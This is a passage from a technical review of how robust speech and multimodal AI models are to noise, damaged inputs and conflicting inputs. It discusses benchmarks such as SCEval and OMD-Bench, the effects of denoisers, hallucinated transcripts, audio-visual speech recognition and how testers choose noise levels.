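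The scores for questions about passages may also make the models look more robust to noise than they are. One sample question is how long Luther's theses took to spread through Germany, and another is whose English Bible translation the Luther Bible influenced. A model may be able to answer such questions from its training, without the recording. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers from 0 to 5, so a vague reply could earn partial credit. Asking the questions with no recording, as Kang and colleagues do for missing inputs, would show how much of the score depends on the audio.

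SALMONN's results suggest that this kind of marking can hide a total failure. With four outdoor sources, its WER was 509%, but it scored 54.6 for following spoken instructions, compared with 58.4 on clean recordings. A model that recognised so little of the speech could hardly have followed the instructions, so the score probably measured something else.

### Audio models that hold up to 0 dB

Two studies from 2025 found much more tolerance. Mousavi and colleagues added white noise to the audio in multiple-choice questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni kept most of their accuracy down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, but it fell steeply below that. Many of the questions are about a speaker's gender or emotion, the language spoken, or the kind of animal heard, so the models did not need to make out every word.

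In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-Audio decide which of two spoken answers was better, or whether they tied. They then added white noise at 1 dB. The model repeated its verdict in 93% of the cases where it had rejected an answer, 85% where it had preferred one and 73% where it had declared a tie. A model guessing at random would repeat a third of the verdicts.

That comparison probably overstates how much of the speech the model understood. Manakul and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-Audio prefers longer answers and tends to favour the first one. Noise doesn't change a recording's length or its place in the order, so the model could repeat some verdicts without understanding the words, and the repeated verdicts could be wrong.

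Zhang, Tian and colleagues compared answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Step-Audio 2 on noisy recordings with the same models' answers on clean ones. Agreement fell more steeply below an SNR of about 10 dB, a higher turning point than Mousavi and colleagues found. The difference may come from the tasks in Zhang, Tian and colleagues' study, which included transcription, and from the noise, which included crowds and traffic. No single SNR limit applies to all speech models.

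### Words that nobody said

When speech is barely audible, a model may still produce fluent text. In the noisiest condition in Saini and colleagues' simulated rooms, the two smallest versions of Whisper had WERs of 117% and 137%, though both score below 10% on clean speech. During stretches of noise or very quiet sound, they repeated phrases or invented whole sentences.

Noise can make speech models invent text even when it doesn't cover any words. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech. The average WER rose only from 4.1% to 6.7% on read English, but from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversations. On Japanese and Korean conversations, the character error rate reached about 140%. The inserted noise never lasted more than two seconds in total, so the models must have written a lot of extra text. Invented text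 is especially dangerous for voice agents because they act on the transcript.

Audio language models can make up explanations as well as words. Mousavi and colleagues asked two models to explain their answers step by step, then replaced the recording with silence or added white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB, which means the noise had a hundred times the power of the original. Another language model rated how closely each explanation matched the one for the clean recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On MMAU, a broad test of audio understanding, Audio Flamingo 3's explanations averaged 3.57 with the noise and 3.65 with silence. It described sounds it could not have heard, presumably by guessing from the question.

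Qwen2.5-Omni more often responded that it could not hear anything, which is the right response. Lower ratings are better in this test, because an explanation should change when the sound disappears. On questions about animal sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's explanations in silence averaged 2.35, compared with 3.01 for Audio Flamingo 3. The difference was smaller on MMAU, where Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 3.39, so it probably guessed there too.

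### Does it help to clean the audio first?

People often run noisy speech through a denoiser before listening to it, but the same treatment can make recognition worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried four denoisers on three audio language models. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio in the classroom scene:

| Denoiser | WER, 1 source | WER, 4 sources | Arithmetic, 1 source | Passages, 1 source | Passages, 4 sources |
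|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 14.6 | 62 | 78.7 | 72.5 |
| noisereduce | 12.9 | 55.7 | 29 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| Audio-Denoising | 5.6 | 30.6 | 55 | 78.9 | 65.2 |
| RNNoise | 7.7 | 36.5 | 46 | 79.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepFilterNet | 7.7 | 32.6 | 44 | 81.3 | 72.7 |

Every denoiser increased the transcription errors and lowered the arithmetic score. With four sources, even the least harmful one doubled the WER. The way noisereduce works suggests why:

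1. It splits the sound into short moments and narrow frequency bands.
2. It estimates the average strength of the noise in each band, and how much that strength varies.
3. It deletes every piece of sound that does not rise clearly above that level.

A filter that removes sounds no stronger than the noise works well on a steady hum, but it may also delete quiet consonants. A recogniser trained on noisy recordings can often pick out a consonant under noise, but it cannot recover one that the filter has removed. The classroom is also a poor setting for testing whether denoising helps. One noise source raised Qwen2-Audio's WER only from 3.5% to 4.2%, so a denoiser could reduce errors by almost nothing but could add many.

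Denoising did sometimes help with questions about passages. With one source, DeepFilterNet raised the score from 78.7 to 81.3. That is above the 79.9 for the original clean recordings, so some of the gain is probably chance. But it makes sense that denoising would help here, because losing a few consonants matters less when the model needs only the gist.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also conclude that traditional filters harm transcription more than neural networks do. Their results for noisereduce fit this conclusion, but it is hard to tell whether those for Audio-Denoising, the denoiser that did the least harm, do too. They describe it as a traditional wavelet method in the main text and as a neural network in the appendix.

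A simpler cleaning method uses a speech detector to remove the parts of a recording in which nobody seems to be speaking. This could prevent a model from inventing words during noisy pauses, but the detector may mistake quiet speech for silence. Mansoor (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, put a common speech detector in front of Whisper and dictated in a whisper. The WER rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Some commercial dictation systems have a similar weakness. Zoom's system and both of AssemblyAI's left out 26% to 28% of the whispered words, while seven others left out at most 3%. Those figures come from one speaker, but in a further test with 107 speakers, a few systems also lost many whispered words and most lost almost none.

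Correcting the transcript after recognition avoids damaging the audio. In *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, a language model chose from and corrected the recogniser's candidate transcripts. At 10 dB, this lowered the word error rate from 3.2% to 2.2% with car noise. It helped less with babble, where errors were more common, lowering the rate from 8.8% to 8.1%.

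Zhang, Tian and colleagues remove noise from the model's internal values instead of from the audio. They record these values for clean requests and for pure noise, and identify patterns that appear with noise but hardly at all with speech. When a noisy recording arrives, their method subtracts those patterns before the model continues. The model needs no retraining, and the researchers report a 6.7% improvement in accuracy over ordinary denoisers. They count an answer as accurate if it matches the model's own answer on clean audio, even if that answer is wrong. The method needs samples of the expected noise, which are easier to collect for a car than for a phone that people carry everywhere.

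## What happens when several inputs are corrupted at once?

Testing each input separately does not show how a model will cope when two of them are damaged together. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about photographs correctly. Typing errors in the questions cost it 10 points, and noise in the photographs costs it 15. The result for both together could still be any of these:

| | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph |
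|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 90% | 75% |
| Question with typos | 80% | 65%, 73% or 45% |

Suppose a model scores 90% on clean inputs, and its accuracy falls by 10 points when one input is corrupted and by 15 when another is. If accuracy is 65% with both corrupted, the losses are additive, because the joint loss of 25 points equals the sum of the separate losses. At 73% they are compensating, because the joint loss is only 17 points. At 45% they are compounding, because the joint loss is 45 points.

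Compensating losses occur when both kinds of damage cause errors on the same items. If typos already make the model answer a question wrong, noise in the photograph cannot lower its score on that question any further. But the score should not normally rise above 75%, because adding noise to a photograph gives the model no new information.

When either input alone is enough to answer a question, corrupting both does more harm than the two separate losses added together. Suppose the photograph of the fruit bowl has the caption "3 apples and a pear". The model can count the apples if the caption is garbled and read the caption if the photograph is noisy, so it fails only when both are damaged. A damaged input can also do more harm than a missing one. If a typing error changes the 3 in the caption to an 8, the model may answer "8", even though it would have counted the apples correctly without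 a caption.

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, use a formula from information theory to separate these cases:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left side is the information that two inputs, X₁ and X₂, together give about the answer Y. R is the part that both contain, U₁ and U₂ are the parts that only one contains, and S is the part available only by combining them. The caption and the photograph have a large R, since both give the number of apples. The question "How many apples are in the bowl?" and the photograph have a large S, since the model needs the question to know what to count and the photograph to count it. Losses are therefore likely to compound when the text is a caption and to overlap when it is a question.

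### How SCEval damages text, pictures and sound

Kang and colleagues designed SCEval, published in August 2026, to test how models handle several corrupted inputs at once. It has 273 multiple-choice items: 100 from Social-IQ, a test about social situations in videos; 96 from VALOR, which uses video clips with their natural sound; and 77 from OmniBench, which pairs still pictures with sound. For a video, the model receives the soundtrack and up to eight frames, one per second. The prompt includes a warning that some of the material may be damaged.

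The researchers tested six Gemini models, from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and eight models that they class as open, including Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They used 14 operators at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. For some operators, the severity is a percentage, so at 70, word deletion removes 70% of the words and muting silences 70% of the clip. For image noise, the severity is only a label, and 70 means Gaussian noise with a σ of 90, presumably on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.35 on the 0–1 scale. That is more than three times the strongest Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench*.

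These are the 14 models' average drops, in percentage points, at severity 70 with one input damaged at a time. Most are calculated from the published scores.

| Text | Pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words: 11.3 | Noise: 11.4 | Muted parts: 7.5 |
| Shuffled words: 11.2 | Covered areas: 3.0 | Removed parts: 7.2 |
| Typing errors: 6.5 | Motion blur: 2.4 | Clipping: 0.6 |
| Broken sentences: 6.1 | Overexposure: 1.5 | |
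| | Darkening: 1.3 | |
| | Defocus blur: 1.2 | |
| | Low resolution: 0.8 | |

None of SCEval's sound operators adds background noise, so it does not test how models perform at a low signal-to-noise ratio. The measured performance drops for covered areas, darkening and missing sound are probably too small, because the researchers removed damaged items that people could not interpret, leaving the easier ones.

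Image noise lowered scores by an average of 11.6 points for the proprietary models and 11.3 for the open ones. The proprietary models scored about 11 points higher on clean items but were no more robust to noise. The drop varied much more between individual models, from 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to 15.7 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Noise also did far more harm than blur, whereas blur did more harm in most of the image tests described earlier. A likely reason is that SCEval's noise is very strong.

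### Are joint losses smaller than the sum?

Kang and colleagues ran 29 combinations of damage on four models. Most combine deleted words, image noise and muted sound. To see whether a combination is worse than any damage to a single input, they calculate a worst-single drop:

worst-single drop = score with the most harmful single corruption − score with the combination

With one damaged input, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had its worst score, 64.10%, when 70% of the words were deleted. With 30% of the words deleted and the heaviest image noise, it scored 63.01%, which is 1.09 points lower. Only three of the 29 combinations of damaged inputs brought the model below its worst score with one damaged input, and none did so for Gemini 3 Flash.

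This is a strict test, because it compares a combination that includes light text damage with heavy text damage alone. The result is different when the severities match. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, deleting 30% of the words lowered the score by 1.4 points and the heaviest noise lowered it by 3.3, but together they lowered it by 10.6, more than twice the sum of the separate losses.

Most losses from corrupting several inputs at once were smaller than the sum of the separate losses. When deleted words were combined with image noise, the average difference was 0.9 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 5.5 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, 7.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. Combinations with sound showed the same pattern, although five of the 16 averages could be due to chance.

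Smaller joint losses would make sense, since the text in SCEval is a question and the model needs both the question and the picture. But some of the joint scores are too high for this explanation. These are the scores with 70% of the words deleted, with the heaviest image noise, and with both:

| Model | Clean | Deleted words | Image noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.15% | 72.57% | 73.57% | 77.75% |
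| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.95% | 67.40% | 67.79% | 71.43% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.63% | 64.10% | 70.37% | 65.88% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.50% | 63.14% | 65.41% | 65.05% |

All four models scored higher with deleted words and noise together than with deleted words alone, and the two Gemini models also scored higher than with noise alone. Stranger still, all four scored higher with shuffled words and noise together than with either alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 75.54% with shuffled words, 73.57% with noise and 83.85% with both, almost its clean score.

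A damaged input cannot compensate for another damaged input, and noise should not make a shuffled question easier to understand. Removing unreadable items does not explain these scores either, since it excluded only about 2% of the noisy pictures and none of the texts. Something else probably differed between the single and joint tests. Until someone repeats both under identical conditions, SCEval is weak evidence that joint losses are smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

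The joint damage did cause real failures. On items whose original answer was still defensible, the worst combination of text and image damage lowered the models' accuracy by 12.0 points and people's by 3.2. When all three inputs were damaged, the models lost 15.5 points and people lost 4.6.

### Which damaged input matters most?

Kang and colleagues conclude that damage to the picture accounts for most of the joint loss. Their evidence is a set of eight combinations in which deleted words, image noise and muted sound each have a lower and a higher setting. This table, calculated from their scores, shows how much the average score changed when one kind of damage went from the lower setting to the higher:

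| Model | Image noise, severity 30 to 70 | Deleted words, 30% to 70% | Muted sound, 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.8 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | −3.4 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −4.2 | −2.0 | +2.9 |

For the two open models, image noise mattered most. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, deleted words mattered just as much, and for Gemini 3 Flash they mattered far more. Muting more sound appeared to help, probably because unreadable clips were removed.

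Tests of all 14 models on a smaller set of 12 combinations also suggest that text matters at least as much as pictures. Damaging text and sound together lowered scores by an average of 4.7 points for the proprietary models and 5.9 for the open ones, more than the 3.1 and 4.2 points lost when pictures and sound were damaged. Text and pictures were the most harmful pair to damage for every model, with average losses of 7.0 points for the proprietary models and 8.9 for the open ones.

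Kang and colleagues also report that all 14 models scored lower with a damaged picture than with no picture, by 1.9 points on average, but the published scores do not support this. Nine of the 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored lower with no picture than with the heaviest noise, which was the most harmful type of picture corruption on average. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 58.1% without a picture and 70.4% with a very noisy one, so it was still getting a lot of information from the noisy picture.

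### Why did deleting more words seem to help?

Under the heaviest image noise, all 14 models scored higher with 70% of the words deleted than with 30%. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.6 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5, and averaged 2.0.

One possible explanation is that the models rely too much on lightly damaged text. A model might follow text that still looks intact, even when it is wrong, but use the image once the text is obviously broken. Kang and colleagues mention such a shift as a possibility, but warn that their results do not identify the cause.

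This explanation is less convincing given what the text contains. SCEval's prompt has a question, answer options, a picture or video frames, and sound. It has no caption or transcript that could compete with the picture, and the text operators change only the question. Some of the controls do not fit this description, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34% with only the question and options but 41% in a "text-only" condition that should have been identical. However, the prompt template has no place for any other text.

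Misplaced trust would therefore have to mean that the model accepts the wrong question. Light deletion can turn the earlier question about apples into one about all the fruit. Heavy deletion could leave only "apples bowl", which is clearly incomplete but still shows that the question is about apples. A model might guess the intended question better from the more damaged version.

Other results count against this idea:

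- With a clean picture and clean sound, going from 30% to 70% of words deleted lowered the score of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by 8.1 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 4.6. If a plausible but wrong question were the problem, deleting more words should have helped here too.
- The reversal also appeared under light image noise, in all four models with detailed results, so it does not depend on a badly damaged picture.
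- It vanished when part of the sound was muted as well. Under heavy image noise, deleting more words then lowered the score in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.0 points.

All 14 models agree, so chance alone is not a convincing explanation. The effect also persisted when the four models had to write a short answer instead of choosing an option. But the agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent experiments would be, because six of the models are Geminis, four are Qwens, and all 14 presumably received the same damaged questions. If the random deletions at 30% happened to remove important words from a few items, every model would score lower. The average difference of 2.0 points equals between five and six items out of 273.

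The most likely cause is the same unexplained difference between tests that made some joint scores higher than the single ones. Repeating the tests with new random deletions, and with the same items at every severity, could show whether this is correct.

### Do models give less weight to unreliable evidence?

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, October 2026) tests more directly which source a model relies on, because its text also contains evidence. It uses 2,765 questions, each with a passage and a picture that support different answers. For example, a passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph shows a blue one. The study combines six levels of image blur with six levels of word replacement, from none of the words to all of them, which gives 36 versions of each item. Neither answer counts as correct,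 so the study measures which source a model follows rather than its accuracy.

The tests covered four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Blurring the picture made the models more likely to give the passage's answer, and replacing words in the passage made them more likely to give the picture's. Both shifts were gradual on average but varied by task. On scanned documents, even the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the picture's answer to the passage's, because blur quickly makes small print illegible.

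Barua and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choice between two damaged sources from separate tests. Their method works like this:

1. Ask the question with no passage or picture, and record the log-odds of the two answers, meaning the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. This is the model's prior, π₀.
2. Ask again with only the passage. The change in the log-odds is the strength of the text evidence, e_T.
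3. Ask with only the picture to get the strength of the visual evidence, e_V.
4. Predict the log-odds with both sources as π₀ + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V, where β_T and β_V are fixed weights for text and vision.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose a model has no prior preference and gives both sources a weight of 1. The passage favours "grey" by 8 to 1 and the clear photograph favours "blue" by 20 to 1. The combined odds of "grey" to "blue" are 8 to 20, so the model gives "grey" a probability of 29%. If blur weakens the photograph's support for "blue" to 2 to 1, the odds become 8 to 2 and the probability of "grey" rises to 80%, even though the photograph still has a weight of 1.

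The researchers fitted the weights to versions in which at most one source was damaged, then tested them on new items with both damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in the log-odds for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. The weights worked almost as well when the researchers covered parts of the pictures and made the passages less relevant, instead of blurring the pictures and replacing words.

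So separate tests can predict a joint result if they record the strength of the evidence for each item. Separate accuracy scores do not contain enough information, because evidence can add up neatly while accuracy does not. Suppose a caption and a photograph each favour the correct answer by 20 to 1 when clean and by 2 to 1 when damaged:

| Condition | Combined odds | Probability of the correct answer |
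|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 400 to 1 | 99.8% |
| One damaged | 40 to 1 | 97.6% |
| Both damaged | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |

Damaging one source lowers the score by about 2 points, while damaging both lowers it by about 20. Small losses in separate tests therefore don't rule out a large loss when both sources are damaged together.

The method also distinguishes a model's preference for text from its ability to read text well. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text evidence only 56% to 68% as heavily as visual evidence. But across all the models and datasets, clean passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as clean pictures, probably because a passage states its answer outright. So a model can follow the text most of the time even though it gives more weight to pictures.

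### When inputs contradict each other

OMD-Bench, a test from March 2026, uses "corruption" to mean replacing an input with conflicting content, not adding noise. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) start with a video, a sound and a text that all present the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replace one or more of these with clear material about something else, such as a guitar. The results show which input a model follows and whether it declines to answer, not how well it copes with noise.

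The benchmark has 255 questions about 27 objects and events. Each question is tested with all eight combinations of original and replaced text, video and sound, once with real recordings and once with AI-generated ones, for a total of 4,080 test items. The ten models tested include Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and two versions of Qwen3-Omni. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the sound. Accuracy was 79.6% when only the text was original, 68.7% when only the video was, and 36.4% when only the sound was.

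People recognised the objects about equally well from each input, between 93% and 95% of the time, so Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' reliance on text. But the inputs may not be equally clear to a model. The results of Barua and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a text because it extracts more evidence from it. OMD-Bench does not measure the strength of the evidence in each input, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a bias towards text.

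Each question has an option to decline. The table shows the percentage of items in the AI-generated version on which the models chose this option when answering without step-by-step reasoning. The top row shows how often human annotators judged that declining was right.

| | Two inputs replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
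| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 22.6 | 61.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

With all three inputs replaced, none of them identifies the original object, and every model answered too often. VideoLLaMA2 hardly ever declined. The models also remained far too confident. Gemini 2.5's average confidence fell only from 99.7% with matching inputs to 96.9% with all three replaced.

The human judgements for two replaced inputs are harder to accept. If the video shows a dog, the sound is a guitar and the text describes thunder, none of the inputs match, and a careful person might well decline to answer. The annotators could usually find an answer, perhaps because the options often included the right answer for the dog but not for the guitar or the thunder. Two Qwen3-Omni models scored more than 60 points lower on these items when they had to answer without options. Declining may therefore be more reasonable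 than the human judgements imply.

Step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to the human rates overall. But it also made Gemini 2.0 decline less often when all three inputs had been replaced, in 51% of cases instead of 81%.

Overconfidence also grows when inputs are damaged rather than contradictory. In SCEval, the models rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. Averaged across four models, the share of wrong answers with high confidence rose from 17% on clean items to 32% when all three inputs had the worst damage.

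### When lip movements help

Speech recognition gives the clearest evidence that one input can compensate for another. Café chatter can hide the difference between "map" and "nap" in a recording, but video still shows the speaker's lips closing for "m" and staying open for "n". Kim (2025), in *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, therefore treats video as a second source of information about sounds hidden by noise.

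In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), white noise at 0 dB raised the word error rate of a speech-only model from 4.4% to 36.4%. A model that also saw the speaker made fewer errors on both clean and noisy recordings. *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) compared audio-only and audio-visual systems under four kinds of noise. The audio-only systems deteriorated much faster, and the paper's own audio-visual method had its largest advantage below 0 dB. Babble was the hardest noise for every system.

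*Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) reports these word error rates for one system that uses both sound and lips:

| Clean | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 21.7% | 33.7% |

The method compares the system's predictions from sound and lips with its predictions from sound alone, and uses the difference to choose the next word. At −10 dB, it made about 8% fewer errors than ordinary audio-visual recognition.

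At −10 dB, most of the useful information may come from the lips. In *Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), four systems got between 19% and 29% of the words wrong on LRS3, a standard collection of recorded talks, when they had only the silent video. If the −15 dB result above comes from the same collection, as its low clean error rate suggests, the audio-visual system did worse than these systems did by lip-reading alone. The noisy sound may then have been worse than no sound. The systems differ, but a tester could check this by muting the soundtrack.

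Video helps less when a model has not learned from realistic examples. Jain and colleagues tested speech from natural video calls, without adding noise. For systems trained on more scripted speech, adding video to the audio lowered the word error rate by at most 1.8 points. After one of these systems, AV-HuBERT, was also trained on video calls, adding video lowered its error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%. The same model still got 69.5% of the words wrong from silent video alone, so an input that is nearly useless by itself can still improve results when combined with another.

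Ryan and colleagues trained a model to rely more often on text when a picture is unreliable, and on the picture when the text is unreliable. Many training sets put the evidence only in the picture so that the model has to use it, which gives the model little practice in checking one input against the other. The researchers had the model write captions for some of its training pictures and added these captions to the text. This reduced errors caused by misleading or damaged pictures by up to 38.3%.

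## How are noise levels chosen?

A model can look robust or fragile depending on how strong the tester makes the noise, and no standard sets the strength. Testers choose levels in five main ways. They copy an existing scale, vary the noise in steps of a physical unit such as decibels, imitate everyday conditions, find the level at which people stop understanding the input, or adjust each type of corruption until all of them lower a reference model's performance equally.

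### Five ways to set a level

Copying the noise levels of an earlier test makes results comparable with earlier ones and keeps testers from picking levels that favor their own system. *SB-RF* (2026), a paper on removing noise from speech, uses the SNRs of an older test, VB-DMD (2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 dB). VB-DMD's training recordings go down to 0 dB, so a system trained on them never faces stronger noise in the test than in training. *SB-RF* therefore adds a harder test with 10,000 recordings at −10 to 0 dB, but results on this test can't be compared with those of earlier systems.

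A series of noise levels in a physical unit, such as decibels of signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), is exact and repeatable by other laboratories, and the resulting curve shows where a model starts to fail. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, used 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB to check whether speech recognisers still reproduced a benchmark's own transcription errors under noise. But equal steps in noise level rarely reduce performance equally. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Canary's word error rate fell slightly, from 2.18% to 2.01%, as the SNR went from 100 to 25 dB, perhaps because its training recordings contained some background noise. Between 0 and −5 dB, it rose by 14 percentage points.

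Noise levels taken from real use give the best estimate of what users will experience. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, although their ImageNet-C benchmark weights its 15 corruption types equally. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly in a quiet room, 85% in a café and 60% in the street. The plain average is 78%, but if people ask 60% of their questions in quiet rooms, 30% in cafés and 10% in the street, the weighted average is 85.5%. The weighted average describes ordinary use well but doesn't show how much less accurate the assistant is in the street.

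*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on speech recognition in more than 1,600 languages, uses existing recordings instead of adding noise. It sorts them by a neural network's estimate of their noise and compares error rates in bands, such as the noisiest 1% and the next 4%. In the 4% band, the stronger of two models still got no more than 10% of characters wrong in any group of languages. The noise is real, but the recordings have no clean versions for comparison. Noisy recordings may also have been made with worse microphones or less clear speakers, so noise may not be the only cause of the errors.

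Setting noise levels by what people can understand keeps the test fair, because a question that people can still answer must still contain the necessary information. The method is expensive, and people differ in how much they understand. In *Communication disorders in subjects with normal hearing*, members of the control group recognised from 30% to 100% of sentences at 0 dB. A model can also beat people because it has adapted to the benchmark. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers in public test recordings, some of the highest-scoring recognisers still wrote the right number, apparently for this reason.

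The last method makes operators comparable by increasing the strength of each one until a reference model loses, say, ten points. Cheng and colleagues similarly used a neural network's estimate of visible difference to match the strength of their image corruptions. Because fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by AlexNet's instead of adjusting the levels. Both approaches make the measurement depend on the peculiarities of one model. If the reference model copes well with noise, the tester has to add so much to lower its score by ten points that people may no longer recognise the picture.

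### What the published levels look and sound like

The image noise levels below are standard deviations on the 0–255 scale of an image file, which SCEval presumably uses too.

| Test | Levels | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (MulTypo) | errors in 10, 40 and 70% of words | two slips in a 20-word message | most words misspelt |
| *VLM-RobustBench*, Gaussian noise | 5, 15 and 26 | hard to notice | obvious grain, large objects clear |
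| Kang and colleagues (SCEval), Gaussian noise | 15, 40, 65 and 90 | fine grain in plain areas | dense coloured speckle over everything |
| Shah and colleagues | 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB | faint hiss | clear background noise, easy to follow |
| Lebryk and colleagues | 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB | soft background noise | noise as strong as the voice |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 dB | soft background noise | almost nothing but noise |
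| *SB-RF*, harder test | −10 to 0 dB | noise as strong as the voice | voice buried in the noise |

An SNR of 40 dB means there is very little noise. *SPRAAKLAB*, a paper on a mobile laboratory for speech research, gives 42 dB as the recommended SNR for its recordings and 30 dB as acceptable. The two mildest levels in Shah and colleagues' suite therefore have about as little noise as a research recording.

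At SCEval's strongest setting, the noise pushes about one in six colour values in a mid-grey area past the end of the scale, so they become 0 or 255. Large shapes remain visible, and annotators rejected only 2.4% of these pictures as impossible to interpret.

Kang and colleagues list SCEval's levels of typing errors as 10, 30, 50 and 70% of characters replaced. Taken literally, the highest level would leave only one or two correct letters in a five-letter word, making the question unreadable. Yet the models lost only 6.5 points on average, and the researchers describe the damaged texts as readable. Perhaps SCEval replaces only characters that scanning software tends to confuse, such as O and 0, in which case 70% means far less damage than it seems to.

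### How noisy is everyday life?

Most measurements of everyday speech come from research on hearing aids. *How Neuroscience Relates to Hearing Aid Amplification* gives an SNR of about 9 dB inside urban homes and −2 dB in background noise outside the home. *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids* describes an earlier study in which 20 hearing-aid wearers recorded their days. In moderate noise (55 to 60 decibels on a sound-level meter), the SNR was 8 to 12 dB. In places louder than 75 decibels, it is usually near 0 dB or negative.

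*Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* based its levels on studies in which the SNR in noisy conversation was most often around 4 dB. Smeds and colleagues calculated the SNRs in the recordings of the 20 hearing-aid wearers and found a peak between 2 and 6 dB. *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids* compares those recordings with the amount of noise its own participants found acceptable. Only quiet situations, which made up more than a third of the total, had a typical SNR above the acceptable level. The typical SNRs in cars, public transport and department stores were all below it.

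These figures suggest that SNRs of 20 dB and above are cleaner than most everyday conversation. Shah and colleagues' noisiest level, 10 dB, is roughly that of an urban home, so their environmental-noise test leaves out cafés, shops and streets. The 5 and 0 dB levels used by Lebryk and colleagues cover much of that range. Levels of −10 and −20 dB are well below anything in these measurements and are useful mainly for finding the point at which a model should say it cannot hear.

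Human hearing gives a similar limit. In *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss*, listeners with normal hearing recognised half the keywords at a signal-to-noise ratio of −1 dB. Those with mild hearing loss needed 0.5 to 1 dB to do the same, and those with moderate to severe loss needed 2 to 3.5 dB, depending on which of two tests they took. About nine tenths of the range in *SB-RF*'s harder test is below −1 dB. At −5 dB, the control listeners in *Communication disorders in subjects with normal hearing* recognised at most 10% of sentences.

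Some models may already exceed this limit. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Parakeet got only 12.2% of words wrong at −5 dB on audiobook recordings. The comparison is rough, because a single missed word can spoil a sentence. The audiobook test also used music and other sounds that may mask speech less than the noise in the hearing tests. Still, a model may be able to use speech that people struggle to understand.

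None of these thresholds applies to every kind of noise. *The Influence of the Type of Background Noise on Perceptual Learning* set a separate level for each noise after a pilot study: −12 dB for a passing car, −15 dB for rain and −20 dB for babble from eight talkers. These levels are far below −1 dB, and it is odd that the lowest is for babble, which is usually the hardest noise. The target accuracy or the method of measuring power may have differed. Decibel values from different laboratories are therefore a starting point, and testers should check them by listening to the mixtures.

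Real speech at a given SNR may also be easier to understand than a test mixture. People in noisy places raise their voices, lengthen their vowels and speak at a higher pitch, which makes their words clearer, whereas test mixtures usually add noise to a voice recorded in a quiet room. But everyday measurements may understate how much noise an assistant will face, because people avoid bad conditions when they can. They might wait for a lorry to pass before speaking to a friend, for example, but may not do the same when speaking to a phone.

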